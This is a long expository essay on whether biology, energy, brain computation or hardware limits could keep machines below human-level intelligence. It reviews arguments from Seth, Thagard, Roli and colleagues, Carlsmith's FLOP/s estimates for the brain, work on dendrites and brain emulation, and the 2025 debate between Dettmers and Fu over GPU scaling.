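A well-known thought experiment supports functionalism. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon part that responds to every possible input exactly as the neuron would have, so the rest of the brain works as before. They then replace the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. The person still behaves the same way and still says that coffee smells good. If consciousness has gone, it either vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron or faded while the person went on describing it. Both seem very odd, so Chalmers and others conclude that silicon can support consciousness.

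The philosopher Ned Block objects that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, the person's experience would change during the operation, whether or not anyone noticed.

Seth adds that exact replacement may be impossible. He cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who points out that neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. He also cites research suggesting that neurons fire some of their pulses to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. To fire at the same moments, a chip would have to keep track of chemical processes it doesn't have. If silicon parts always behave a little differently from neurons, the person's behaviour will change too, and there is less reason to think that consciousness would survive.

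In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Paul Thagard raises more practical problems. Chips are much larger than the groups of neurons they would replace, they run at different speeds, and they need electricity instead of glucose. Thagard compares these chips to artificial hearts. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in 1982, but decades later they still used artificial hearts only as temporary replacements.

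These are good objections to the thought experiment, but they have little bearing on performance. The thought experiment assumes silicon parts that can do what neurons do, so it was never evidence that such parts are possible. Without that assumption, the question is open. Performance also doesn't require exact copying. A cochlear implant does the work of thousands of sensory cells in the inner ear with a couple of dozen electrodes at most, and many users can follow speech on the telephone. Hearing is simpler than thinking, and the implant still relies on a living brain to interpret its signals. But just as a pump that doesn't have to fit inside a chest can move more liquid than a heart, a machine that doesn't have to work alongside neurons needn't match any of them.

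### Seth's case for life

Seth's own view, *biological naturalism*, is that only living things can be conscious, though some living things may not be. (Searle used the same name for a slightly different view.) In outline, the argument is as follows:

1. The brain perceives by predicting the signals from the senses and correcting its predictions when they are wrong. What a person experiences is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals.
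2. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body, such as blood pressure, and help to keep it within safe limits. Emotions and moods are how this regulation feels.
3. Regulation goes all the way down. Every cell, including every neuron, constantly rebuilds itself and maintains its own boundary, which biologists call *autopoiesis*.
4. The processes behind experience are therefore continuous with the processes of staying alive, and may be inseparable from them.

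The last step is the most doubtful. Even if consciousness evolved to keep bodies alive, it might not need a living body. Seth doesn't claim to have proved that a conscious machine is impossible, and he allows that something could be alive without being carbon-based.

Seth also says that the argument applies specifically to consciousness, not to everything the brain does. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) describes current AI systems as arguably intelligent already, at least in some ways, and expects them to "get smarter still". *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, an article he published in *Nature* in October 2026 with Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, concludes that silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious "no matter how intelligent it is" (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026). That conclusion gives no reason to expect a limit on intelligence.

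In *Unconscious by default*, another neuroscientist, Steve Fleming (2026), thinks the article separates intelligence and consciousness too sharply. The article defines intelligence as performing functions of any kind, so whatever an AI system can do counts as more intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness. Fleming also finds it arbitrary to suppose that only consciousness might depend on biological details, since planning and imagination might depend on them too.

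That would turn biological naturalism into an argument about performance. Seth's earlier paper considers the same possibility, that some forms of intelligence might rely on processes that only living tissue has and that no simulation can copy well enough. So far this is only a possibility, and Fleming points out that even if researchers did identify such a process, computers might still be able to reproduce it.

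Seth also suggests that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. If an ability did require consciousness, and only living things were conscious, machines would lack that ability. But we can test whether a machine has the ability. If it does, then either the machine is conscious or the ability doesn't require consciousness.

### Energy and mortal computation

Thagard's main argument is about energy:

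1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material that uses it.
3. So information processing depends on its material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. The third line is clearly true in that sense. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers, which is 25 million times as much and about what a nuclear power station produces. *Neuromorphic* chips, which imitate the way neurons signal to each other, use far less. But this kind of dependence doesn't rule out getting the same result another way. A journey depends on fuel in the same sense, because changing the fuel can make an important difference to the speed and the cost, but a diesel train and an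 electric train can reach the same station.

Thagard points out that differences in quantity can become differences in kind. For example, an animal that thinks too slowly gets eaten, and cooking let early humans get more energy from their food, which allowed larger brains and eventually led to language and art. This is a good reason to take energy seriously, but it gives little reason to doubt machines, because a computer, unlike a brain, can draw on a power station. Thagard accepts that the argument doesn't show that AI is impossible, and that engineers might succeed by ignoring how human minds work. The argument concerns both consciousness and performance, but its point about performance is how much energy it takes.

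The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of *mortal computation* shows how a computer's material and energy use are connected. Ordinary software is "immortal" because if one computer breaks, another can run the same program and get the same results. This is possible only because engineers make chips behave identically when they process 0s and 1s, which takes extra energy. In mortal computation, the devices aren't uniform, and each learns its task by using its own physical irregularities. This can take much less energy, but what one device has learned won't work on another and is lost when the device breaks.

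Seth describes a real case in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some of the circuits turned out to depend on how far their parts were from the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by putting the chips in fridges set to different temperatures.

Seth argues that brains are too efficient to be running immortal computations, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal and can't simply be moved to silicon. Analog brain waves would be a good example, if Miller, Brincat and Roy are right about them. Mortal computation may be a problem for anyone who wants to upload a mind. But one of Thompson's circuits learned to tell a high tone from a low one, and an ordinary digital circuit can do that too, with more parts. The material affects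 how efficiently a computation runs and whether anyone can copy it, but that doesn't mean another material can't do the same job.

Digital machines have an advantage in that what they learn can be copied. A company can copy a trained neural network onto thousands of computers in hours, whereas a surgeon with 30 years' experience can pass on only what she can teach, and her students take years to learn it.

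### New uses for an engine block

In contrast to these arguments, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue directly that machines will be less able than people. They don't rely on consciousness, and they think that even bacteria have a simple form of what computers lack. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things. An engine block, for example, can serve as a paperweight, and one can crack a coconut on its corner.
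2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from a fixed set of categories, so it can find only the uses that are already implicit in them.
4. An organism can go beyond its categories because it has to keep itself alive. It therefore has needs and goals, which make some features of the world matter to it.
5. So no algorithm can have general intelligence.

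The third step depends on what counts as implicit. Roli and colleagues say a robot could work out how to open the coconut if it knew that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as discovering a new use, but a person who cracked a coconut on an engine block would probably rely on the same three facts.

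Neural networks that learn from data don't start with an explicit list of categories. Roli and colleagues reply that the network's design and training still fix the categories implicitly. But a category can be implicit in this sense and still be new, just as a new English novel is implicit in the alphabet.

The fourth step doesn't explain what the robot is missing. The robot in the example already has the goal of opening coconuts, but it can't tell that hardness will be useful and that moving the block to the left won't be. Hunger wouldn't help it work that out. A hungry person who has never seen a coconut opened still needs knowledge, imagination or luck. People also often solve problems that matter only to their employers. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, again stresses that living things manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals. Even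 if machines can't set their own goals, one that pursues other people's could still be extremely capable.

Roli and colleagues also claim that an algorithm's outputs depend only on its inputs, not on the history of its internal organisation. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that language models have plenty of internal history, in the weights they learned during training and in the text they have processed so far.

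Several of the paper's examples would make reasonable tests of what machines should be unable to do. One is stopping a leak in a ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape. Another is a puzzle that pairs strings of digits with numbers. It is hard to solve as algebra but easy for anyone who notices that each number counts the closed loops in the digits, so 8096 gives 5. Experimenters would need new examples, because these are probably in language models' training data.

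Roli and colleagues also give the example of mathematical discovery, which they say depends on insights that are not algorithmic. They mention Andrew Wiles's account of proving Fermat's Last Theorem. As a prediction about what machines can do, this has not held up well. In December 2026 Fleming described AI's recent progress as "staggering advances in mathematics". Any correct proof is a deduction, including Wiles's, so it would not set machines apart from mathematicians to reply, as Roli and colleagues do about chess programs, that a machine's surprising results are still only deductions.

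They call one objection to their argument "quite serious". Perhaps nobody could distinguish a sophisticated imitation of an organism from a real one by its behaviour, and then the argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account explains more about living things, such as how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't identify a task that machines will fail at. They also compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem. Any formal model of an organism leaves out some of its behaviour, but the model can always be extended to include it. As with Lucas's argument, the missing behaviour then varies from one model to the next, and no particular task is beyond all of them.

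### Machines made from living cells

Even if intelligence required living matter, people could try to build machines from it. Roli and colleagues suggest this themselves, since their argument is only about algorithms. They are "curious (and also apprehensive)" about the idea, because people might not be able to control a machine that chose its own goals.

Simple computers that use living neurons already exist. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its collaborators reported that about 800,000 neurons on a chip had got better at a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. Electrodes signalled the position of the ball to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. In 2025 the company launched the CL1, a computer that contains living human neurons, and early in 2026 a developer used the company's technology to get neurons to play the shooting game *Doom*. The neurons played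 better than random but much worse than a good human player.

Other laboratories use *organoids*, small three-dimensional clumps of tissue grown from stem cells. In 2023 a team at Indiana University converted recordings of eight people's voices into electrical pulses and sent them to a brain organoid. An ordinary program then identified the speaker from the organoid's responses about 78 per cent of the time.

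A cheap digital computer can do all of this. The Pong culture had about one neuron for every 100,000 in a human brain. Cultured cells also need constant feeding, they typically survive for only months, and nobody can copy what they have learned onto another chip. They are attractive for computing mainly because they might eventually use much less energy. On Seth's view, they are also better candidates for consciousness than any ordinary computer, because they are alive.

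If human-level intelligence required living tissue, growing enough of it and connecting it correctly could take a very long time. But brains grow from single cells in every pregnancy, so no law of nature prevents tissue from developing this way.

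## How much computation does a human brain do?

Even if a digital computer could in principle do everything a brain does, it might need more computing power than anyone can afford. To judge that, we need to estimate the brain's computation in a unit that also applies to computers. The usual unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. Published estimates for the brain vary widely, from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations a second, mostly because people disagree about how much of the brain's detail a computer would have to reproduce.

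### Bricks and steel

Brains don't work with floating-point numbers, so Carlsmith (2020) asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to asking how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job as a steel one. His report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. The minimum could be much lower than the amount that would be enough, since the brain is only one design.

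The answer depends on which details of the brain matter to the task. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a brain simulation would need 10^15 FLOP/s to model whole populations of neurons, 10^18 to model a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 to include the brain's metabolism, and 10^43 to include the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith chooses a level by looking at the signals between cells. What happens inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest.

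### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on a direct count:

1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, sending a *spike* (a brief electrical pulse) to its synapses.
3. So between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
4. Each arrival raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage a little. One addition can represent that, and 100 operations would leave room for complications such as the way the effect fades over time.
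5. The total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Some can, but firing takes energy, and Carlsmith cites a calculation that if neurons fired an average of only 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. A very simple model, the *integrate-and-fire* neuron, adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold, which takes roughly 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which uses differential equations to describe the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million. For 10^11 neurons, the totals are 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s, so even the Hodgkin–Huxley model stays within the range.

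Learning and slower chemical signals also add to the brain's computation. Carlsmith guesses that they don't add much, because most of them are slower or less precise than spikes, but some of the experts disagreed.

The count could also be far too high, because much of what neurons do may be redundancy or noise. Similarly, estimating a computer chip's computing power from the computation needed to simulate every transistor would give a figure thousands of times too high, because a single multiplication involves thousands of transistors.

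### Comparing the brain with machines that see

Another method starts with a machine that already does part of the brain's work and scales up its computation to the whole brain. Carlsmith's shorter article, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the figures. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 operations to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. If fully human performance at this task would take 100 times as much, and the task occupies between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

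Carlsmith calls the two assumptions "very made-up", and other reasonable choices give between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. Estimates based on the retina, whose job is better understood, vary even more. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which led to estimates between 10^12 and 10^15 for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output suggest between 10^16 and 10^20, though these networks may use far more computation than the job needs.

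### What 20 watts allows

Physics limits what anything can do with the brain's 20 watts. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always costs energy. A stored bit is either 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings have to make up for this by taking in some heat. The least energy that erasing one bit can cost is

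E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this *Landauer limit* is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing 20 watts by it gives about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, the most a brain could manage if it spent all its energy on them.

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. If a chip adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, nobody can recover the 3 and the 5. An ideal computer that erased one bit per operation could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the brain's power. If it erased eight bits per operation, it could do about 10^21 FLOP/s. Today's multiplier circuits erase many more bits per operation, which would lower the figure to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

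But the limit applies only to erasing information. A machine that replaces 3 and 5 with 3 and 8 has erased nothing, because subtracting 3 from 8 recovers the 5. In theory, a computer can do almost any calculation reversibly, with very few erasures.

We also can't infer from the limit how many operations a computer would need to imitate a brain. Pouring a glass of water takes very little energy, but simulating every molecule of it would take a supercomputer a very long time. Similarly, a brain that erased few bits could still take many operations to copy. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more operations than the limit suggests, but he bases this partly on experts' judgement and doesn't consider the method conclusive. The brain is also probably far from the limit. One estimate he cites is that neurons and synapses use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum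 energy.

### The central figure and later estimates

Overall, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

Later work has mostly kept the figure or raised it a little. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from Carlsmith's figure and raises it to about 3 × 10^16, on the grounds that brains are highly efficient. None of these estimates uses new measurements of the brain, so their agreement is weak evidence for the figure.

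*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It assumes that each neuron performs 1,000 to 10,000 operations each time it fires, and that it fires at the maximum possible rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. The result is an upper limit that no brain has the energy to reach. At one spike a second, the same formula gives about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

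### Is one neuron a deep network?

The main argument for a much higher figure concerns *dendrites*, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Dendrites can produce local spikes of their own, although the simplest models treat them as wires. In one set of recordings from living animals, these local spikes were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body.

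The AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued from such findings that a single neuron resembles a whole convolutional network, a type of artificial network often used for images. Dettmers (2015) estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s and called this a lower bound because it left out the work of proteins and genes. Dettmers concluded that a "technological singularity", in which machines far outstrip people, is unlikely this century. But Dettmers put the average firing rate at about 200 spikes a second, over 100 times what the brain's energy supply seems to allow.

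Better evidence came in 2021 from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (described in Beniaguev, 2023, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*). They took a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex, fed random spikes into its synapses, and recorded when it fired. They trained artificial networks to predict the firing to within a thousandth of a second. A network with one hidden unit can predict the firing of an integrate-and-fire neuron, but predicting the detailed neuron took a network with between five and eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose response depends on the local voltage, so that inputs arriving close together can strengthen each other. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, one hidden layer was enough.

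Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer version does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions to simulate each millisecond of a neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain with 10^11 neurons might require 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Human neurons may require even more computation than this. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, artificial networks of every depth tested imitated a human neuron less accurately than a rat neuron.

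However, the network was this large partly because it had no memory and had to process a stretch of past inputs again for each prediction. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a few internal values that fade slowly, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. The model also adds up the inputs on each branch before combining the branches. It predicted the same simulated neuron's spikes about equally well with around 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network.

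If each of those numbers takes one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, a neuron needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s and a brain needs nearly 2 × 10^18. That is a thousand times less than 2 × 10^21, but still above Carlsmith's range. This estimate is probably also too high, because it treats every neuron like one of the largest in the cortex. About three quarters of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs.

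Carlsmith also gives a general reason to doubt that dendrites increase a neuron's computation enormously, which he credits to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Dendrites form a tree whose branches only merge on the way to the cell body, so there can't be more merging points than inputs. A neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and then applies a threshold-like function requiring 10 operations would use 1,010 operations in total. If ten branches each add 100 of those inputs and apply their own function before the neuron combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. The argument is weaker if the branches have to update every millisecond while their synapses are mostly silent, because the branches could then account for most of the computation.

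A neuron may be hard to imitate without doing any sophisticated computation, just as a hurricane takes a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by trying to teach a real neuron a task that a deep network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates of the brain's computation.

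Complex neurons could still be useful. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks from the 2023 model neuron and varied the complexity of each neuron. When the total number of adjustable values was held fixed, neurons of intermediate complexity did best, both at adding spoken digits and at predicting text. This might help explain why the cortex has such complex cells. But adding more neurons also improved the results, so a machine with simple units may be able to make up the difference by using more of them.

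### One chip and one data centre

Nvidia's B300, an AI chip in wide use in 2026, can do about 5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second and draws up to 1,400 watts. Eight bits are probably precise enough, since the size of a synapse seems to store fewer than five bits. By Carlsmith's central figure, one chip is five times as fast as a brain but uses 70 times the power. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical data centre that draws a gigawatt, with 2,000 watts per chip to include cooling and other equipment.

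| Estimate for one brain | FLOP/s | Chips | Power | Brains per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 0.2 | 400 watts | 2,500,000 |
| Top of the range from counting spikes | 10^17 | 20 | 40 kilowatts | 25,000 |
| Spieler and colleagues' neuron, times 10^11 | 2 × 10^18 | 400 | 800 kilowatts | 1,250 |
| Beniaguev's network, times 10^11 | 2 × 10^21 | 400,000 | 800 megawatts | 1 |

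If one of these estimates is right, the speed required doesn't rule out a human-level machine, although under the last estimate the machine would be extremely expensive. Simulating every molecule in the brain, at 10^43 FLOP/s, would take over 10^21 such data centres, but nobody has given a good reason to think that performance depends on that much detail.

The hardware needs memory as well as speed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10^15 bytes. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding that much would take about 3,500 chips and 7 megawatts, even if a single chip could do the arithmetic. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain-sized simulation, he had nowhere to store 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, so his program recomputed the wiring at every step. An AI system that doesn't copy the brain may need much less memory.

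Dettmers argued in forum comments around 2020, under the name tim_dettmers, that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation at 20 watts because it would overheat. But a machine isn't limited to 20 watts, though whether chips can get much better is a separate question.

### Worms, flies and mice

The best way to find out how much detail matters would be to build a brain in a computer (*whole-brain emulation*), leave out details and see what stops working. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review progress towards this in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

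The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Researchers have mapped the wiring of several adult fly brains, and a single graphics chip can simulate a nervous system of that size. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the review, led a project that combined the fly's wiring with very simple integrate-and-fire neurons. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed. For that circuit, the wiring seems to matter more than what happens inside each cell. But the circuit handles only one reflex, and nobody has shown that such a model could control everything a fly does.

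The roundworm *C. elegans* has proved hard to simulate, though it has only 302 neurons. Models with simulated bodies now reproduce some of its behaviours, but in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on one such project, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Researchers lack data rather than computing power. Even at Beniaguev's figure of 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating all 302 neurons would take about a thousandth of one B300's computing power. But a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how the chemicals that drift between cells change the cells' behaviour.

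A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped all their connections. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) reports a 2023 estimate that the images needed for a map would cost $200–300 million and that checking them by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Large clusters of chips have run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but the neurons were highly simplified and nobody knew the real wiring. Such simulations show what computers can handle, but they provide very little evidence about whether the simulated neurons are detailed enough to produce thought, which Zanichelli and colleagues regard as an unresolved question. They add that the main hardware problems for mammal-sized simulations are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, rather than arithmetic.

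### Running a mind and training one

A brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s covers the computation needed to run software that already works. In machine learning, producing that software usually takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations per picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A computer could therefore be fast enough to run a human-level mind long before anyone has enough computing power to train one.

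People need training too, and twenty years of it at 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. *GATE* cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 10^25 operations. That is about 16 times as much, yet GPT-4 was not as capable as an adult across the board. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, twenty years takes 6 × 10^25 operations, which is more than GPT-4 used. Neither comparison is quite fair, because evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to replace that head start.

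Training takes a lot of computation, but a developer has to do it only once. Hardware that can do 10^25 operations in 100 days runs at about 10^18 FLOP/s. If a human-level system needed 10^15 FLOP/s to run, the same hardware could then run more than a thousand copies at once, if it had enough memory.

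## Will hardware limits stop machines short of human level?

Most estimates of the brain's computing power are within reach of today's chips, but developing a human-level AI system could take far more hardware than running one. AI has improved partly because developers could buy much more computing power every few years. If that growth ended too soon, machines might stay below human level even though no law of physics forbids them to reach it. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers, who had argued in 2015 that a technological singularity was unlikely this century, made this case in December 2025 in an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

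### Dettmers's forecast

Dettmers criticizes people who predict AGI for treating computation as an abstract idea when it is a physical process. A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can combine them, and this takes longer the further away they are. Chips therefore have small, fast memories next to the arithmetic circuits and larger, slower ones further off. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient much faster than moving data does, so most of a modern chip's area now holds memory. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but the memory couldn't supply them with data fast enough.

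The essay's other main premise is that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. In particle physics, for example, each new test of the fundamental laws requires a more expensive machine than the last. Similarly, each improvement of the same size in a language model takes several times as much computing power as the one before. For years this was affordable because GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI, kept getting better for the same price.

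Dettmers thinks this ended around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that can each help only once, such as circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Using even fewer bits would bring trade-offs instead of clear gains. Better ways of connecting chips would still help, but Dettmers expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. The cost of progress would then rise exponentially, leaving "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". He thinks a superintelligent machine could not get around this, because chips and the transformer (the design behind most language models) are already close to the best that physics allows.

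Dettmers also says that true AGI would have to do physical work, and he expects robots to have a limited impact because data about the physical world is so expensive to collect. By this definition, a machine that equalled skilled people at every kind of mental work but couldn't fold laundry would not be AGI, so the essay's title could be right even if machines reached human level. Dettmers still considers AI useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text, and said that a model had written over 95 per cent of the essay from his dictation.

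### The memory bottleneck

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, and runs on a single B300, the Nvidia chip used as an example earlier. To produce a token, the chip must read every weight from memory and do about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition.

1. The chip has to read 70 gigabytes. Its memory can deliver about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so this takes 8.75 milliseconds.
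2. It has to do 140 billion operations. At 5 × 10^15 a second, this takes 0.028 milliseconds.

The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Doubling the speed of the memory would nearly double how fast the machine generates text, whereas adding twice as many circuits would make no noticeable difference.

The usual remedy is to serve many people at once. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for the next token of every conversation, so it does more arithmetic for the same amount of reading. The table assumes the chip can read and calculate at the same time.

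| Conversations at once | Reading weights | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 ms | 0.028 ms | 114 | 114 |
| 30 | 8.75 ms | 0.84 ms | 114 | 3,400 |
| 300 | 8.75 ms | 8.4 ms | 114 | 34,000 |
| 3,000 | 8.75 ms | 84 ms | 12 | 36,000 |

With 300 conversations, the memory and the arithmetic circuits are both busy nearly all the time. Beyond that, each user waits longer and total output hardly rises. Real systems do worse because the chip also has to read stored results from earlier in each conversation, and conversations can't share those. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* describes how companies that serve models from the Chinese company DeepSeek put more users on each chip, which lowers the cost per token but makes everyone wait longer.

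Moving data also takes energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives rough figures of 5 × 10^-12 joules to fetch one bit from a chip's main memory and 1.5 × 10^-13 joules for one 16-bit operation. At those rates, generating one token for a single user would take 2.8 joules for fetching data and 0.02 joules for arithmetic.

Dettmers is right that a chip's advertised speed can be misleading, but memory is improving too. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the rate at which a GPU can read data from memory rises two- or threefold with each generation, although the delay before the data starts to arrive has not improved. The memory bottleneck makes text slower and more expensive to produce, which is different from limiting its quality.

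### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers the same month with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI, a cloud company where Fu also works, summarises the reply in its *Research POV* (2025). According to the summary, even the best training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running finished models often uses less than 10 per cent. Better software could put some of the idle capacity to use. Fu also points out that existing models don't yet show what the newest hardware can do, because developers trained them on older hardware. The newest clusters, with more than 100,000 chips each, had barely come into use when Fu wrote.

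The first point allows only limited gains, because a developer who uses 20 per cent of a chip can improve by at most a factor of five. Chip use is low for finished models partly because of the memory bottleneck, but software can ease it. In *speculative decoding*, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chip reads each weight once for several tokens. If the large model accepts four tokens per pass, the text arrives nearly four times as fast. Fu's company uses this method, according to *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the MAD Podcast episode on which the two men debated in January. Fu said there that AI agents had become good enough to help write *kernels*, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip works.

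Later figures support the point that models lag behind the hardware. The research group Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest at that time had the equivalent of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a site Amazon built for Anthropic has since reached the equivalent of roughly 700,000. When Dettmers wrote the essay, nobody had seen what models trained at such sites could do.

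### How close are chips to their energy floor?

Dettmers thinks that GPUs have almost nowhere left to go. Ho and colleagues tried to calculate how much room physics leaves for the standard kind of chip, known as CMOS. They counted the energy a chip loses when its transistors switch and when it charges the wires between them. For one operation this is

E = NQ + NCLV²

where N is the number of transistors that switch, Q the energy lost per switch, C the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage), L the average length of a wire, and V the voltage.

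The smallest possible Q depends on the Landauer limit, but a transistor operating at that limit would make constant errors, so Ho and colleagues allow about 10 to 350 times as much. They take N to be between 30 and 3,000 for a simple operation on 4-bit numbers, and V to be between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. Sampling across all the ranges, they get a best estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule.

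To compare this with the H100, they convert it to 16-bit operations, which take about 16 times as much energy. That gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, while an H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12. The best possible CMOS chip would therefore be about 200 times as efficient as an H100, give or take a factor of roughly five. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, chips would reach that limit in about 20 years.

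By the central estimate, a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, or 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. An H100 is about 36 times less efficient. If the estimate is right, the physical limits on energy use would still allow a chip about six times more efficient than the brain. That limit is optimistic, however, because it mainly counts the energy used in the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, rather than the energy used to move data over longer distances to and from memory, which Dettmers emphasises.

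Recent progress has also been slower than physics allows. The H100, from 2022, does about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second on 700 watts, and the B300, from 2025, does 5 × 10^15 on 1,400 watts, so the B300 does only about 25 per cent more operations per watt. It runs three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, for models that can use them, but Dettmers says this kind of feature can help only once. The pattern he describes in the essay is therefore real, even if the physical limit is further away than he suggests.

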